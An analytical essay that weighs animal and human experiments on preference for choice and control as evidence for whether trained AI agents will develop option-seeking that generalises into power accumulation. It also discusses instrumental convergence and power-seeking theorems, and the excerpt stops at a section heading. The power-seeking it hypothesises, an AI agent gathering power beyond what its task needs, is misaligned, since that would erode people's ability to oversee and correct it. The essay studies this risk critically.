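# What animal and human drives for control tell us about power-seeking in trained AI agents

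## The argument from animal drives to AI, and the terms it uses

Many animals, including people, prefer a situation that offers a choice to one that does not, even when choosing earns them nothing extra. This tendency is called choice preference. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, found it in pigeons. The birds could peck for access to either two lit food keys or only one. The food came on the same kind of schedule either way, but the birds pecked more for access to two.

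Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence ask a related question, which is whether AI agents will try to gain power. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, often over many steps. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including outcomes for others. Evolution may have given pigeons and other animals a liking for control because control is useful for almost everything. If so, training, which also shapes behaviour by its results, might give AI agents something similar.

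Control is the degree to which an agent's actions determine what happens to it or around it. Something has intrinsic value to an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps the agent get something else. A train ticket has only instrumental value for most travellers. Option-seeking is acting to keep courses of action open or gain new ones, whether or not the agent needs them. Power accumulation is gaining more and more power, beyond what the agent's task requires.

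### The five steps

1. Animals and people value control for its own sake.
2. Evolution put that valuation there, because control serves many ends, from finding food to escaping predators.
3. Training resembles evolution in the respect that matters: both preserve whatever dispositions led to success, over many situations in which control was useful.
4. So training may install option-seeking in AI agents by default.
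5. Option-seeking generalises into power accumulation.

"By default" means as a result of ordinary training, when nobody has aimed for the trait or against it.

This chain of argument combines claims from several writers, none of whom makes the whole argument. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010), a review of psychological and brain research, argues for the first two steps, that the desire for control is innate and that natural selection favoured it. It does not discuss machines. Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* does connect evolved drives to AI, through the hypothesis that evolution favours empowerment (a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses). But Cannell draws a largely hopeful conclusion, that a safe AI could simply aim to empower people.

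*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an old argument close to steps 4 and 5. A model trains on a great variety of tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and the model will "generalize the lesson" to the real world. The argument does not involve animals, and Amodei does not accept it as proof. He calls it a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions, but he thinks a less tidy version of the danger is real. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues that rewarding agents for gaining power during training tasks could leave them wanting it for themselves.

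Popular versions of the argument tend to leave steps out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum that evolution shows that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. The remark leaves out the hard part, which is whether training works enough like evolution to support the comparison.

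### How training works

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour becomes more likely when reward follows it. After the agent acts, a program written by the designers computes the reward, which is a number. In a maze game, the program might give 1 point for reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. At first the agent moves more or less at random. When a run reaches the exit, the training procedure makes the moves of that run a little more likely in similar situations, and after thousands of runs the agent heads for the exit fairly directly. Developers train language models to act as agents in much the same way, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. In many set-ups, later rewards count for less, because the procedure multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for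 about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. This matters for options because an option usually brings reward late, if at all.

Gradient descent is the method used to adjust a neural network during training. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and large models have billions or more. A computer measures the error in the network's output, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that error, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0, the slope of the error is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves *w* to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. In reinforcement learning, the small steps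 are towards higher expected reward. Nobody writes preferences into the parameters by hand. If a trained agent prefers to keep its options open, either that preference raised its score during training or it came along with something else that did.

### Where the chain could break

Step 1, that animals value control for its own sake, fails if something else explains the behaviour. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023), a study of choice preference, names curiosity and exploration as alternative explanations. A subject that is exploring may want to sample the possible outcomes in order to exploit the best of them later. Convenience is a less plausible explanation. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) reviews evidence that animals and people prefer to choose even when choosing takes more effort.

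Choice also differs from control. If both keys deliver the same food on the same schedule, the second key gives the pigeon no more influence over its meals. Leotti and colleagues treat choice as the means by which an animal exercises control, which is reasonable as a general account. But *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023) points out that most research on control has examined whether an animal can start or stop something pleasant or unpleasant (such as a loud noise), not choice as such. Step 1 depends on both bodies of research being about the same underlying value.

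Step 2 attributes the preference to evolution, so the argument as written fails if each animal learns the preference during its own life. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, left both possibilities open. Natural selection may have favoured birds that prefer to choose, or a bird may learn from experience that what it wants at the moment is more often available when it has a choice. The second possibility should not be very reassuring about AI, because a pigeon that learned from food rewards to like having a choice is in some ways more like an agent trained by reinforcement learning than a pigeon that hatched with the preference.

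Step 3, the comparison between training and evolution, has drawn the most direct criticism. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders also select, but with foresight and for traits they want, which may well include docility. Boudry and Friederich are responding to a slightly different argument, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, that AI systems will themselves compete and undergo natural selection. Their objection also applies to step 3, because if the people who run the training decide what counts as success, training need not favour the traits that evolution favoured in the wild. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry answers a group of biologists and AI scholars who reject the pair's conclusion. Step 3 could also fail because an animal cannot plan every act around its eventual number of descendants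 and relies on a ready-made liking for control instead, while an agent whose reward arrives at the end of each task may not need such a shortcut.

Even if the comparison holds, training might not install option-seeking (step 4). Perhaps the training tasks rarely reward spare options, or the agent learns to work out each time whether an option is worth pursuing, which is a skill and not a taste for options. Amodei adds that language models first learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and take on a range of humanlike motives from it, and that later training can teach them how to go about a task as well as what to achieve. A model that has learned acceptable methods has less reason to derive power-seeking from its goals. But human writing also contains many characters who want power, and Amodei says a model might pick up such a personality.

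Step 5 makes the largest inference in the argument. An agent that likes to have two routes open may have no use for two thousand, and keeping an option is different from taking one away from somebody else. The step fails if option-seeking stays small, for example if the agent only habitually reserves slightly more computing time than it needs.

The whole argument is less likely to be right than any one of its steps. For illustration, if a reader gave each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). If the argument fails, that would not show that AI agents won't seek power, because there is another argument for expecting them to, which doesn't rely on animals.

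### Power as a means, power as an end, and dominance

That other argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. An agent that manages deliveries and one that wants to store grain both have reason to secure more warehouse space, though neither values warehouses for their own sake. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim in a mathematical model. In many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most possible reward functions. The theorem is about optimal behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has instincts.

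Philosophers disagree about how far the claim goes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes it precise by supposing that an agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured. A convergent instrumental goal is then one that the agent will more likely than not have reason to pursue. Tarsney wrote partly in answer to two sceptics: Gallow, who accepts some convergent goals but not power-seeking, and Thorstad, who finds that the existing theorems do not support the fears based on them. Tarsney finds at least an element of truth in the claim about power, but also that it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. "Default" has a different sense in this debate, where it refers to what an agent would have reason to do under most possible goals. Training does not draw goals at random,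 so a tendency could be the default in Tarsney's sense and still be absent from the agents that developers produce.

The claim that AI will seek power as a means is therefore about goals and circumstances. Pigeons' preference for two keys over one adds very little to it. If more warehouse space helps with deliveries, it helps regardless of what pigeons prefer.

A separate claim is that AI will value power for its own sake. Such an AI would keep gathering power even after power stopped being useful to it. The animal evidence bears on this claim because the experiments are designed to remove any benefit from choosing and test whether the preference for it remains. The evidence is indirect, because it applies to the kind of AI people fear only if a preference for choice extends to a preference for power.

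Some doubt that valuing something as a means can be neatly separated from valuing it as an end. In a reply to TurnTrout, the essayist Gwern argued that a good agent will keep some spare computing power without being able to say what it is for, much as people buy insurance, and that calling this drive "intrinsic" adds nothing. Every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. This seems right about agents' inner workings, where the two may be impossible to tell apart, but less convincing about their behaviour. The two kinds of agent should behave differently when keeping spare capacity has a drawback and clearly will never be useful, because the one that valued it only as a means should give it up once it understands the situation.

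Dominance is a wish to rank above others or to have them obey. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. LeCun similarly told ThePrint (2026) that people's desire to dominate comes from being social animals, not from intelligence. He may well be right, but this doesn't refute the claim that AI will seek power as a means, because an agent can push others aside while pursuing another goal without caring where it ranks. A pigeon pecking for a second key while alone in a chamber is no evidence about dominance either way.

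### How much an observation should count

The pigeons' preference can be evidence about a claim about AI and still barely change how likely that claim is. The usual measure of how much an observation should change the likelihood of a hypothesis is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose you wonder whether your neighbours are on holiday, and you notice that their car is missing. If they are away, the chance of a missing car is perhaps 95 per cent. If they are not, it is still about 50 per cent at noon on a working day, because they drive to work. The ratio of these chances is 95/50, or 1.9, so the missing car is weak evidence that they are away. At three in the morning, the car would be missing only about 2 per cent of the time if they were at home, so the ratio is 95/2, or 47.5.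 Multiplying the ratio by your earlier odds that they are away gives the new odds. If the earlier odds were 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent, the missing car raises the probability to about 17 per cent at noon and about 84 per cent at night.

For the animal evidence, the hypothesis is that training gives AI agents a preference for having options, and the observation is that pigeons and people have this preference. The strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the observation would be if training did not give AI agents the preference. If the pigeons' preference came from something with no counterpart in training, they would peck for the second key whatever AI agents were like, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

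## Testing whether animals and people value control for its own sake

A pigeon that pecks at two keys may like having a choice, or it may just be collecting food from both. Experimenters distinguish these explanations by letting the animal decide whether to have a choice at all.

### The free-against-forced test

The test has two stages. In the first stage, the subject picks one of two branches. In the second, the free branch lets the subject choose between two or more options, while the forced branch has only one usable option. The subject gets food or money only at the end of the second stage, and the experimenter makes the best available reward the same in both branches. A subject that keeps picking the free branch is therefore not doing it for a bigger reward.

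In pigeon experiments, pecks on a first-stage key do nothing until an unpredictable time has passed, often about 30 seconds on average. The next peck opens the branch behind that key. Each key usually has its own timer, so a hungry bird does best to peck both, and the share of pecks on each key shows how much the bird prefers the branch behind it. In the second stage, the first peck after a fixed time, such as 20 seconds, brings food. The experimenter also moves the free branch from one side to the other, because many birds favour a side. Suppose a bird makes 60% of its pecks on the left key when the free branch is on the left, and 44% when it is on the right. The midpoint is 52%, so the bird slightly favours the left, but in both cases its pecking shifts 8 percentage points from that midpoint towards the free branch.

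Monkeys and people usually select a branch at the start of each trial, and the experimenter counts how often they select the free-choice branch. *Choice versus no choice*, a review of applied research with people, lists 22 experiments that measured whether participants preferred to choose, and 18 of them used this method.

### Rats and birds

Voss and Homzie popularized the two-stage design in 1970 with rats in a maze. *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rats selected a path with a choice of routes over a direct path, although both led to the same outcome. But a path with several routes also gives a rat more to explore, so the result does not show that the rats wanted the choice itself.

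Similar doubts apply to the pigeons that pecked for access to two lit keys rather than one. Two keys give more light and more places to peck. They may also carry more information, and Catania found in the same series of experiments that pigeons prefer informative signals, such as key colours that show which key will produce food. Catania and Sagvolden removed these differences by lighting four keys in both branches, with three green and one red in the free branch and one green and three red in the forced branch. Green keys could produce food and red keys never did. Both branches therefore gave the same amount of information, but the birds still consistently preferred the free branch.

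Key size matters too, because two keys of the usual size give a bird twice the area to peck. Catania and Reich, in *Key area versus number of keys in the pigeon's preference*, equated the total area and still found the preference. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, then tested the preference for choice against key size. The birds usually chose a forced branch with one medium key over a free branch with two small ones, but they reliably preferred a free branch with two medium keys to a forced branch with one large key. They disliked small keys but didn't care much whether a key was medium or large, so a preference for larger areas cannot explain the second result. The first result shows that the preference for choice is weak enough for a dislike of small keys to outweigh it.

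In perhaps the most telling pigeon experiment, the birds hardly used their choice. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, gave pigeons a green key that delivered food after 20 seconds in both branches. The free branch also had a yellow key that delivered food after 40 seconds, and the forced branch had a red key that never produced food. Each visit ended with the first food delivery, so a bird that pecked green gained nothing from the yellow key. The birds pecked green almost exclusively, and all their food came from it, but their first-stage pecks shifted towards the branch with the yellow key. The researchers compare this to a diner who nearly always orders seafood but still slightly prefers a restaurant that also serves meat.

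The effect was small. In a typical case, the bird made about 52.5% of its first-stage pecks on the side with the free branch, roughly the preference one would expect if one key gave 52.5 food deliveries an hour and the other gave 47.5. The effect was also fragile. Of the five birds in the main results, one showed only a passing shift and another became too variable to keep testing. The researchers left out two more birds from pilot versions because of equipment faults and a strong preference for one side.

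In a master's thesis, *Choosing to choose*, Goldsmith (2013) repeated Catania's comparison of two keys with one, using six hens, and found the same preference for two keys. In that set-up, a bird that pecks more on one side also tends to enter that branch more often. When Goldsmith changed the timers so that the hens entered both branches equally often, the preference weakened. Shortening the first stage should have strengthened the preference, but it did not restore it to its original level.

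### When birds turn down a choice

Pigeons in one experiment came to prefer having no choice. In *Escape from freedom*, Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981) let the birds choose between two branches. The free branch had a red key, which gave food at once but only briefly, and a green key, which gave four seconds of food after a delay. The forced branch had only the green key. When the red key gave two seconds of food, the birds strongly preferred the free branch and always pecked red. As the researchers cut this towards a quarter of a second, the birds began to peck green even in the free branch, and they also began to prefer the forced branch. According to Goldsmith's account of the experiments, this preference persisted when the researchers randomised the positions of the keys, and a further test showed that the birds did not simply dislike having a second key. Perhaps the red key was a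 temptation they did better without. Whatever the reason, pigeons do not value every extra option, although a spare one did make a branch more attractive in the experiment with the yellow key.

Animals can also reject an option that offers more choice if it is inconvenient. In another experiment, three pigeons could earn food either by pecking a single key a set number of times or by pecking each of several keys once, in any order. All three preferred the single key until it required three to five times as many pecks as the alternative. With several keys, the birds could choose the order but had to move from key to key, and the number of keys seemed to matter more than the total effort or time.

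Novelty also affects preference for choice. In *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, Ono (2004) first gave pigeons only forced branches, only free branches or a combination of the two. In later tests, the birds' preferences quickly shifted to whichever kind of branch they had not met recently. A pigeon could therefore seem to like or dislike choice simply because one branch was more novel. Experimenters can address this by giving the animals equal experience of both branches before the test.

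The most recent challenge, *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026), proposes that pigeons may simply prefer a certain location for the second-stage key. A bird that prefers the left-hand key can peck it every time when both keys are lit, but only some of the time in the forced branch, which lights one key in changing positions. This is a serious alternative explanation for the simpler experiments. It fits the experiment by Catania, de Souza and Ono less well, because there the birds pecked the same middle key in both branches. But that experiment used only a handful of birds, so repeating it with more would be more useful than another comparison of two keys with one.

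### Monkeys that choose the order of their work

The monkey results are harder to explain by the appearance of the keys. In 1999, Suzuki tested long-tailed macaques with a design like the one used for pigeons. Perdue and colleagues report that the monkeys did not avoid the choice in order to go straight to their favorite option, and that they picked the free-choice branch more often as it offered more of the better options.

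Perdue and colleagues tested six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys on a computer. Each monkey had to complete the same four short tasks, such as chasing a moving circle with a cursor or matching pictures, and could earn a food pellet on each trial. At the start of a round, the monkey selected one of two icons. One icon let the monkey choose the order of the tasks. The other gave a random order in some experiments and a "yoked" order in others, meaning it repeated the order the monkey had last chosen. The yoked version is the stricter test because the monkey gets an order it likes either way, and the only difference is whether it chooses that order itself.

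At first, over ten pairs of icons with 30 test rounds each, no monkey significantly favoured the free icon over either alternative. With about 480 test rounds on a single pair, roughly half the monkeys came to prefer free choice to a random order. By the third long set of icons, all 11 preferred it, choosing it in 67% to 99% of rounds. One macaque, Han, chose it in 39% of rounds in the first set, 51% in the second and 99% in the third. The monkeys apparently had to learn what the icons did, so an experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that they were indifferent to choice.

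However, a random order often puts a monkey's favourite tasks late. Those tasks may be faster, so a monkey that chooses the order may also get food sooner, as Perdue and colleagues acknowledge. The yoked version removes this advantage, and the monkeys' preference for choosing was much weaker in it. Only one of the 11 monkeys showed the preference in the first long set. In the third, four of the five macaques showed it, at between 55% and 64%, but none of the five remaining capuchins did.

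The researchers report that no monkey preferred the yoked icon, but their statistical test only checked whether monkeys chose the free icon more often than chance. In one set of 480 rounds, a capuchin called Logan chose the free icon only 23% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be luck. He may have disliked the picture on the icon, since the effect vanished with the next pair. Liking a picture could similarly raise another monkey's choices of the free icon to 60%, so the yoked results are only weak evidence. The uniform preference for the free icon over a random order is much harder to attribute to pictures.

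### People who pay to choose

Munuera and colleagues ran the most thorough version of the test, on people, in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*. On each test trial, participants selected either a free branch, where they chose between two abstract pictures, or a forced branch, where they had to select the picture the computer indicated. A large green euro sign marked a reward. Before each test, participants completed a training phase with equal numbers of free and forced trials, in which they learned how often each picture paid.

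The experiment with equal rewards had 58 participants, and the better picture in the free branch always gave a reward as often as the forced one. Another 36 people took part in the experiment on how much reward people would give up to have a choice, in which the researchers made the forced picture give a reward increasingly often.

| Experiment | Forced picture pays | The two free pictures pay | Free branch chosen |
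|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 50% of the time | 50% and 50% | 65% |
| Equal rewards | 75% | 75% and 25% | 62% |
| Equal rewards | 100% | 100% and 0% | 66% |
| Price of choice | 75% | 75% and 25% | 68% |
| Price of choice | 85% | 75% and 25% | 49% |
| Price of choice | 95% | 75% and 25% | 39% |

When rewards were equal, participants chose the free branch in 64% of trials overall. In one condition, one free picture always gave a reward and the other never did, while every forced trial gave a reward. Choosing therefore could not improve the outcome, and because of occasional mistakes, participants earned a reward on only 98.9% of free trials. They still selected the free branch about two-thirds of the time.

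From the price experiment, the researchers estimated that people would on average be indifferent between the free and forced branches if the forced picture paid 88% of the time, about 17% more often than the 75% available through choice. Even when it paid 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 participants sometimes selected the free branch. This is weaker evidence of a preference for choice than it seems, because people often spread their selections around when one option clearly pays better. Participants judged the odds fairly accurately. When asked how often each picture paid, they were no more mistaken about the free pictures than about the forced ones.

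The prices are hard to convert into real money because the euro signs did not add up to a payment. Participants received 40 euros, including a 10-euro bonus that they expected only if they performed all the trials correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that large direct payments would eventually remove the preference. Some evidence suggests that it persists when the stakes are real but modest. In a 1997 experiment by Suzuki, which Goldsmith describes, people earned points that they could exchange for money. They preferred the free branch when it paid at least as much as the forced one, and had no preference when it paid less.

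People also differed a lot. Of the 58 participants in the experiment with equal rewards, 41 preferred the free branch on average and 17 did not. Munuera and colleagues explain the differences with a reinforcement-learning model that has two parts. One is a bonus, *b*, added to whatever a person earns by choosing freely. The other is a weight, β, between 0 and 1, for how much the person looks at the best outcome of a choice and not the worst. The value of the free branch is then

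β × (best option) + (1 − β) × (worst option) + *b*.

A somewhat pessimistic person might have β = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1 (made-up values). When both free pictures pay half the time, the free branch is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to this person, and the forced branch is worth 0.5. When the free pictures pay 75% and 25% of the time, the free branch is worth 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.75, the same as the forced branch. When one always pays and the other never does, the free branch is worth 0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the forced branch is worth 1, so the person prefers the forced branch. About 28% of the participants fitted this pessimistic pattern. Most of them shifted toward the forced branch as the worst outcome got worse, although they rarely or never picked the bad picture.

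For 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free branch, the best model included the bonus, so optimism about outcomes does not account for their behaviour. This result doesn't explain where the bonus comes from, and any term that represents a liking for choice is bound to improve a model of people who have that liking. Comparing the bonus with a fixed leaning towards the free branch is more informative. The bonus fitted better, which suggests that people value a reward more when they have chosen it themselves.

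### The rival explanations

If people chose the free branch out of curiosity or to explore, their preference for it should fade as they have less left to learn. Munuera and colleagues found that the preference was present from the start of the test, after training had already taught people the odds, and did not fade. When every picture gave a reward half the time, the preference started lower and rose.

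If people chose the free branch for variety, they would use both of its pictures. But when one picture always gave a reward and the other never did, most people stuck to the rewarded one. They might still have liked the possibility of variety, so in one version of the task the computer picked at random between two pictures in the forced branch. The forced branch then offered at least as much variety as the free one, and people still chose the free branch in 69% of trials.

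Another possible explanation is that choosing something makes people like it more. After a close decision between two holidays, a person may emphasize the merits of the one they booked. This could make the free branch seem better, since only free choices would have this effect. But the effect seems to require options of similar value, and people have no need to justify picking a picture that always brings a reward over one that never does.

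The subtlest alternative explanation is a statistical bias in learned values. Suppose two pictures each pay half the time, but after a few trials a person estimates 40% for one and 60% for the other. Someone who values the free branch by its best option will put it at 60%, which is too high. The forced branch has only one picture, so its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, has this bias, so an artificial agent could prefer having a choice without valuing choice itself. The bias depends on noisy estimates, so it disappears when the best picture always pays and the person has learned this, but people still preferred the free branch under those conditions.

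The block with certain rewards thus provides much of the evidence against these rival explanations. They cannot operate there, so something else must contribute to the preference for choice, though they may still play a part when rewards are uncertain. That something else could be a dislike of following instructions. The forced branch requires people to press where the computer indicates, and a person who wanted to avoid this would behave exactly like one who wanted to choose.

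### Having a choice and having a choice that matters

A preference for choosing does not by itself show a preference for control. To test for control, Munuera and colleagues had a computer sometimes replace the picture a person had selected with the other one, in both branches. The participants were the same 36 people as in the price experiment, and every picture paid 75% of the time. With no swaps, they selected the free branch in 69% of trials. This fell by only 2.4 percentage points when the computer swapped 15% of selections and 5.4 points when it swapped 30%, and the change was not statistically significant.

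As swaps became more frequent, people who had just done a forced trial became less likely to return to the free branch, while people who had just chosen freely kept choosing it as often as before. In the second stage, people took account of rewards only when the computer had kept their selection. After a swap, they tended to repeat their original selection whether or not they had been rewarded. The researchers interpret the reluctance to return as a sign that the free branch loses appeal when it offers less control, and the repetition as an attempt to hold on to control.

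Both interpretations are possible, but together they make it hard to refute the idea that people wish for control, because either falling or steady interest in choosing would count as evidence for it. Participants also had little control to lose, since every picture was equally likely to bring a reward and their choice affected only which picture appeared. The experiment's clearest finding is that people like choosing even when it doesn't affect what they earn.

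Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, studied choices that affect the outcome. They measured instrumental divergence, which is how much the available actions differ in their likely results. If two buttons on a vending machine give the same chance of each drink, the divergence is zero. In their experiment, 24 students imagined playing slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Some machines gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30%, and others gave blue 70% of the time and red 30%. The students first picked a room with two machines and then had to use those machines for six plays.

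To calculate the divergence of a room, one first averages the odds of its two machines. In a room with one machine of each kind, the average is 35% green, 35% blue and 30% red. One then measures, in bits, how far each machine is from that average:

0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.3) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The other machine gives the same figure, so the room has a divergence of 0.7 bits. A room with two machines of the same kind has a divergence of 0. When the tokens were worth the same on average in both rooms, the students clearly preferred the mixed room.

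This preference could have been a taste for more colours, since the mixed room offered three and the other two. Mistry and Liljeholm ran a second experiment with another 24 students, in which the computer played in one of the two rooms, alternating between the machines. The mixed room still produced all three colours when the computer played in it, but these students did not prefer it. They also preferred playing for themselves more strongly when both rooms were mixed than when neither was. People seem to care more about making the selection when it affects the result.

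Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that such control may have intrinsic value, but their design doesn't rule out a practical motive. Every few rounds, they changed what the tokens were worth after the students had already committed to a room. Suppose green tokens became worth $2, blue $1 and red $3. A machine that mostly gave green was then worth $2.30 a play on average, and one that mostly gave blue was worth $1.60. A student in a mixed room could switch to the better machine, but a student with two identical machines could not. Preferring the mixed room was therefore sensible insurance against these changes. Mistry and Liljeholm also conclude that students gave up money, which was imaginary, for flexibility. This conclusion depends on valuing the mixed room at $1.95, the average of its two machines, but a student who always used the better machine would have made $2.30 and lost nothing.

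Munuera and colleagues removed the benefit of choosing and still found a preference for it, but this provides little evidence about control. Mistry and Liljeholm gave people real control over results, but the preference they found could be instrumental. Together, the studies make a fair case that people like choosing for its own sake, and a weaker one that they value control for its own sake.

### Evidence from the brain

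Brain imaging adds a little support. Leotti and Delgado showed people one signal before trials where they could choose and another before trials where they could not. According to Mistry and Liljeholm, the signal for a coming choice produced more activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that often responds when people expect a reward. Scientific American's *Any Choice Is Good Choice*, a news item about recordings from the reward centre of rats, concludes that being able to choose is a reward in itself.

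But activity in the ventral striatum cannot show why an animal or a person expects something good. The area also responds to signals for food and money, and those signals are valuable because of what follows them. A person who has learned over many years that choices tend to turn out well could respond the same way to a chance to choose. The brain evidence does make it less likely that people pick the free branch merely out of habit, without expecting anything good from it. Earlier work by Liljeholm and others found that activity in part of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, increased with instrumental divergence. However, the task did not measure whether people preferred divergence, and the brain can track how much control a person has without that person valuing it.

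### What a sound test needs

A good test equalises the total reward in the two branches, as well as how often the subject enters each one, how long it waits, and how much experience it has of each beforehand. The forced option should be one that the subject would have picked anyway, as in the yoked version of the monkey test. The experimenter should swap icons and positions between the branches and use statistics that can detect a dislike of choice as well as a liking for it.

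The subject also has to know that the extra option is useless. This is the hardest condition to meet, because a spare option is nearly always worth something to an animal that is unsure what will happen next. Experimenters can help by keeping the rewards fixed and certain for a long time and checking that the subject has learned them. They can also make the subject give something up to get the choice, especially real food or money. If the preference disappears when the subject has to give up even a tiny amount, it may only have been a way to break a tie between equally good options.

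To test whether subjects value control itself, an experimenter would have to vary how much their actions affect events while keeping the reward and the number of options fixed. For example, people could choose between two pieces of music they like equally, while the experimenter varies how often a machine plays the one they chose. If they would pay to have their choice played, that would be better evidence that they value control than experiments that compare having two keys with having one.

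An average of 64% can include both people who nearly always choose and people who avoid choosing, yet such averages are often read as describing everybody. Animals that show no preference may not have learned what the icons mean yet, as the monkeys' slow start shows, so a missing preference doesn't prove indifference. A preference for control in an experiment that doesn't reward it also doesn't prove that animals value control for its own sake. They may arrive with a liking for options that led to rewards elsewhere, and a few weeks in which those options go unrewarded may be too short to undo it.

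## Finding where the preference for control comes from

A pigeon that prefers having a choice may have hatched with that preference or learned it while feeding. Catania and Sagvolden left both possibilities open, calling the preference "phylogenic" if it comes from natural selection and "ontogenic" if it comes from the animal's own experience. If pigeons learn the preference, having a choice could become attractive in itself after leading to enough good meals, just as the sound of a tin opener can become attractive to a cat.

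Natural selection and experience can also produce the preference together. A bird might inherit only a readiness to learn that having a choice is useful, and then develop the preference through experience. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, because nearly every animal in these experiments had months or years of experience as well as an evolutionary history.

### The case that the preference is innate

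Leotti and colleagues conclude that the desire for control is "not something we acquire through learning". They rely on evidence from many species, infants, the brain and stress.

Pigeons, rats, monkeys and people all show the preference for control, so it may well be very old. But animals of each species could also learn it individually, since they all learn from reward and having a choice usually brings more of it. An animal that can reach two feeding places, for example, will generally eat better than one that can reach only one. The animal evidence does count against the idea that the preference comes only from a culture that prizes freedom, since pigeons show it without being taught to value autonomy.

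Zoo animals provide better evidence of an innate need. Leotti and colleagues report that species with larger home ranges in the wild pace more in captivity and lose more of their young, although they don't have these problems in the wild. The link between a species' natural range and its problems in captivity suggests that the animals inherit a need, but it may be a need to roam rather than a need for control. Giant pandas and polar bears became calmer when keepers gave them access to an extra area, but this gave them more space and variety as well as more choice.

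The evidence from infants is about control more than choice. Researchers let four-month-old babies learn that their own actions produced a reward, and then broke the connection. The babies became upset even when the rewards kept coming, so all they had lost was their influence. But they had just learned to expect that influence, and they may have been upset because the expectation was broken. They could also have learned to value control before the experiment, since four months is long enough to learn that crying brings milk.

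If children learn the preference from experience, it should grow stronger with age. Ackerlund Brandt (2013), in *An Evaluation of the Value and Conditioning of Choice as a Reinforcer*, tested this with 30 preschool children aged between 31 and 62 months. After naming a picture, a child could either pick one of five identical treats or let the experimenter pick one from an identical plate. Twenty children preferred to pick for themselves, ten had no clear preference, and none preferred the experimenter's pick. Six of the 15 children under four had no preference, compared with four of the 15 older ones. The difference is in the direction expected from learning, but one as large would often arise by chance. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large change with age.

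Leotti and colleagues also use evidence from the brain to argue that the preference for control is inborn. Rewards produce more activity in the striatum, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, when people choose freely. In monkeys, some neurons there respond to the expected value of a particular action, such as choosing left. But a learned preference could also show up in the striatum. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* proposes both an inherent appetite for choice and learning from prediction errors, which are differences between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Leotti and colleagues' diagram of how choice works also includes learning, since a reward from a chosen action reinforces both the action and the opportunity to choose.

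Restraining a rat does it no direct physical harm, but it raises the rat's heart rate and stress hormones and can cause stomach ulcers. Rats are also much less stressed by shocks they can escape than by shocks they cannot. This protection depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. When experimenters disable this region, rats react to escapable shocks as if they were inescapable. Stimulating it helps rats cope better with inescapable shocks.

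These results show that control matters to rats, but not that rats value it for its own sake. Control over a shock is very useful, and being held still may frighten a rat because, in the wild, it usually means that something has caught it.

*Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review that covers the neuroscience of control, reports strong evidence that animals and people expect no control by default, and that when they detect some, brain circuits switch on that suppress helplessness. Psychologists used to assume the reverse. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* recounts that dogs that had repeatedly received inescapable shocks later made no attempt to escape shocks they could avoid. Psychologists called this learned helplessness and assumed that the shocks had destroyed a natural expectation of control. The newer evidence undermines the idea that animals are born expecting control,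 but they could still be born with the ability to detect control and a liking for it once they find it.

Leotti and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They think experience probably changes how much people want to exert control, and they list as an open question whether choosing is rewarding apart from its consequences. Their evidence makes some inborn contribution plausible, but learning could account for most of the preference for control.

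### Teaching people to prefer a choice

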